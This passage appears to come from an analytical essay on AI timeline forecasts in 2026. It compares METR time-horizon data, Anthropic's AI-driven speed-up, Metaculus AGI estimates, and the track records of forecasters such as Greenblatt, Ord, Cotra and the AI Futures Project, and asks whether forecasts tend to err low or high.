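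METR's November figure for the part of Anthropic's speed-up due to AI was much higher, at about 1.7. The square-root rule gives 1.7 only if AI has made labour about four times as productive, so the gap depends on whether researchers have really become that much more productive. Greenblatt seems to agree that this is the crux. In the title of a piece on the reading list for 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, he says he would radically shorten his timelines if Mythos had made Anthropic's employees four times as productive.

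The two figures are only roughly comparable, because Greenblatt was describing the field in April and METR was describing one company, Anthropic, in October. METR's ratio for all developers was 1.4, which is closer to Greenblatt's view. Bot Mutiny reports two explanations that METR offers for Anthropic's higher ratio: the scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than others do. If the earlier scores were too low, part of the 1.9 does not reflect a real acceleration. Even so, most of METR's range lies above what Greenblatt expected.

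### Those who expect a slowdown

In a 2026 Effective Altruism Forum discussion of his essays about AI and compute, Toby Ord said he expected "appreciable slowing in 2027+" because further gains from reinforcement learning are becoming more expensive. *METR Time Horizons* also predicts a slowdown, but gives a median of only three years until artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. A forecaster can expect both a downward break and very capable AI soon, because a slowdown does not undo past growth.

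Greenblatt also belongs partly in this group. He expects compute growth to begin slowing within about three years, as chip production or investors' willingness to pay reaches its limits, and he already sees some signs of a memory chip shortage.

METR's assessment of Anthropic is some evidence against a slowdown as early as 2027. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, METR says it found no significant bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would prevent further progress over the next twelve months. It was not confident of this, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information. The assessment also covers only the period to autumn 2027, so Ord could still be right about most of the period he has in mind.

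AGI forecasts on Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter predictions, moved later while METR's time horizons were growing faster. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that in February 2026, Metaculus forecasters gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033. Both dates were two years later than in the forecasts from a year earlier. By late July, Metaculus's own list of questions showed a median of October 2032, slightly earlier than in February.

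The move to a later date does not necessarily mean that forecasters expect a slowdown, because the question also requires robotic skills, which lag behind. Someone could believe that software ability is growing faster than ever and still choose a later date because robots had disappointed. Over a longer period, the forecast has moved earlier, since the Metaculus median was about 50 years away as recently as 2020. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review of the field by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), finds the same movement toward earlier dates in expert surveys and in models based on compute.

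### Central paths and missing probabilities

Of these forecasts, only the pilot survey attaches a probability to a break in the trend, and it has no counterpart for a slowdown:

| Forecast | Central expectation | Chance of a faster trend | Chance of a slower trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR pilot, August 2025 | None | 20% (experts) or 8% (superforecasters) for a tripling | Not asked |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel, spring 2026 | 80% horizon of 3 to 3.5 hours at end of 2026 | None published | None published |
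| Kokotajlo and Lifland, April 2026 | Current doubling time of 4 or 4.5 months | Only through milestone dates | Only through milestone dates |
| Greenblatt, spring 2026 | Faster progress in 2026 than in 2025 | None for the growth rate | None for the growth rate |
| Ord, 2026 | Slower from 2027 | None | None |
| Metaculus, February 2026 | AGI by 2033 | Only through milestone dates | Only through milestone dates |

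A forecast with a range of dates allows for both faster and slower progress. Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project puts the chance of an Automated Coder at 60% by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035, which leaves a 20% chance of a much longer wait. The group's model produced 70% and nearly 90%, but he lowered both figures because they seemed too confident. Greenblatt puts the chance of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 at a little under 30%, and his median for a slightly weaker milestone is early 2031. The institute's experts give an even wider range for AGI. Assuming it arrives this century, they put the chance at 25% before 2039, 50% before 2050 and 25% after 2065.

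But a forecaster may give a late date because they think the milestone is far away, rather than because they expect slow growth. The experts' definition of AGI requires AI to outperform a very good professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost, and someone could expect that to take until 2050 without any slowdown. Likewise, Kokotajlo's change from three years of work to one need not mean that he expects faster growth. To infer the expected trend from a forecast date, a reader needs to know the starting point and the milestone the forecaster had in mind, and the milestone is usually less clearly defined than the date or the starting point.

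### The track record

Forecasters' recent errors on AI benchmarks were mostly underestimates. For example, AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute (2025).

Cotra's forecasts also soon looked too low. In January 2026, the record horizon was about five hours, and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. She set her forecast higher in case the recent, faster trend continued. A month later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), on her blog Planned Obsolescence, she wrote that her forecasts for software engineering already felt much too conservative. In April, Mythos Preview came close to the horizon that the long-run trend had implied for December.

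Scenario forecasts have erred the other way, by predicting faster progress than has occurred. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes AI taking over its own development within a few years. The group found in April 2026 that events were moving about 65% as fast as in the scenario, and in August about 70% to 90% as fast, depending on the measures. Lifland also thinks one of the group's earlier models, which put a milestone slightly harder than the Automated Coder in December 2028, was less accurate than his own guess of 2030. METR's November report may improve the scenario's score on one point, since Mowshowitz puts the doubling of Anthropic's pace several months ahead of the *AI 2027* timeline.

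Everyday work is another exception. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam counts *AI 2027* among the forecasts that greatly overestimated AI's horizon on research tasks inside OpenAI and Google, and finds that the gap is growing. Using earlier data, Greenblatt had estimated in the spring that horizons on internal company tasks were only two or three times shorter than on METR's tasks, and he saw no sign of that gap growing rapidly.

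Greenblatt's 2025 forecast of time horizons, the AI Futures Project's 5.5 months, Cotra's January forecast, and those of the panel's experts and superforecasters all look too low. These five forecasts are far from independent, because they all concern the same METR series and two models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, account for most of the surprise. The evidence is therefore closer to one large miss than to five, and the chance of all five being too low is higher than the 3% it would be if each had an independent even chance. The year-end forecasts have also not yet resolved, and Sarma and colleagues name the lack of resolved forecasts as a main weakness of the whole field.

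Even a real bias toward underestimating would be hard to use to predict the next error. Once forecasters notice the bias, they correct for it, as Kokotajlo and Greenblatt did this spring, and the next error depends on whether they corrected enough. A forecaster who could reliably predict that next year's revision would be toward faster growth should make that revision today.

When forecasts repeatedly miss in the same direction, the cause is usually a break that has already happened. After a speed-up, someone who expects the old trend to continue will forecast too low every year. Training compute is the clearest case. After 2012, a forecaster who assumed its old growth rate would have underestimated the largest training runs year after year. By 2017 it would have seemed obvious that such forecasts were too low, but the next break was a slowdown.
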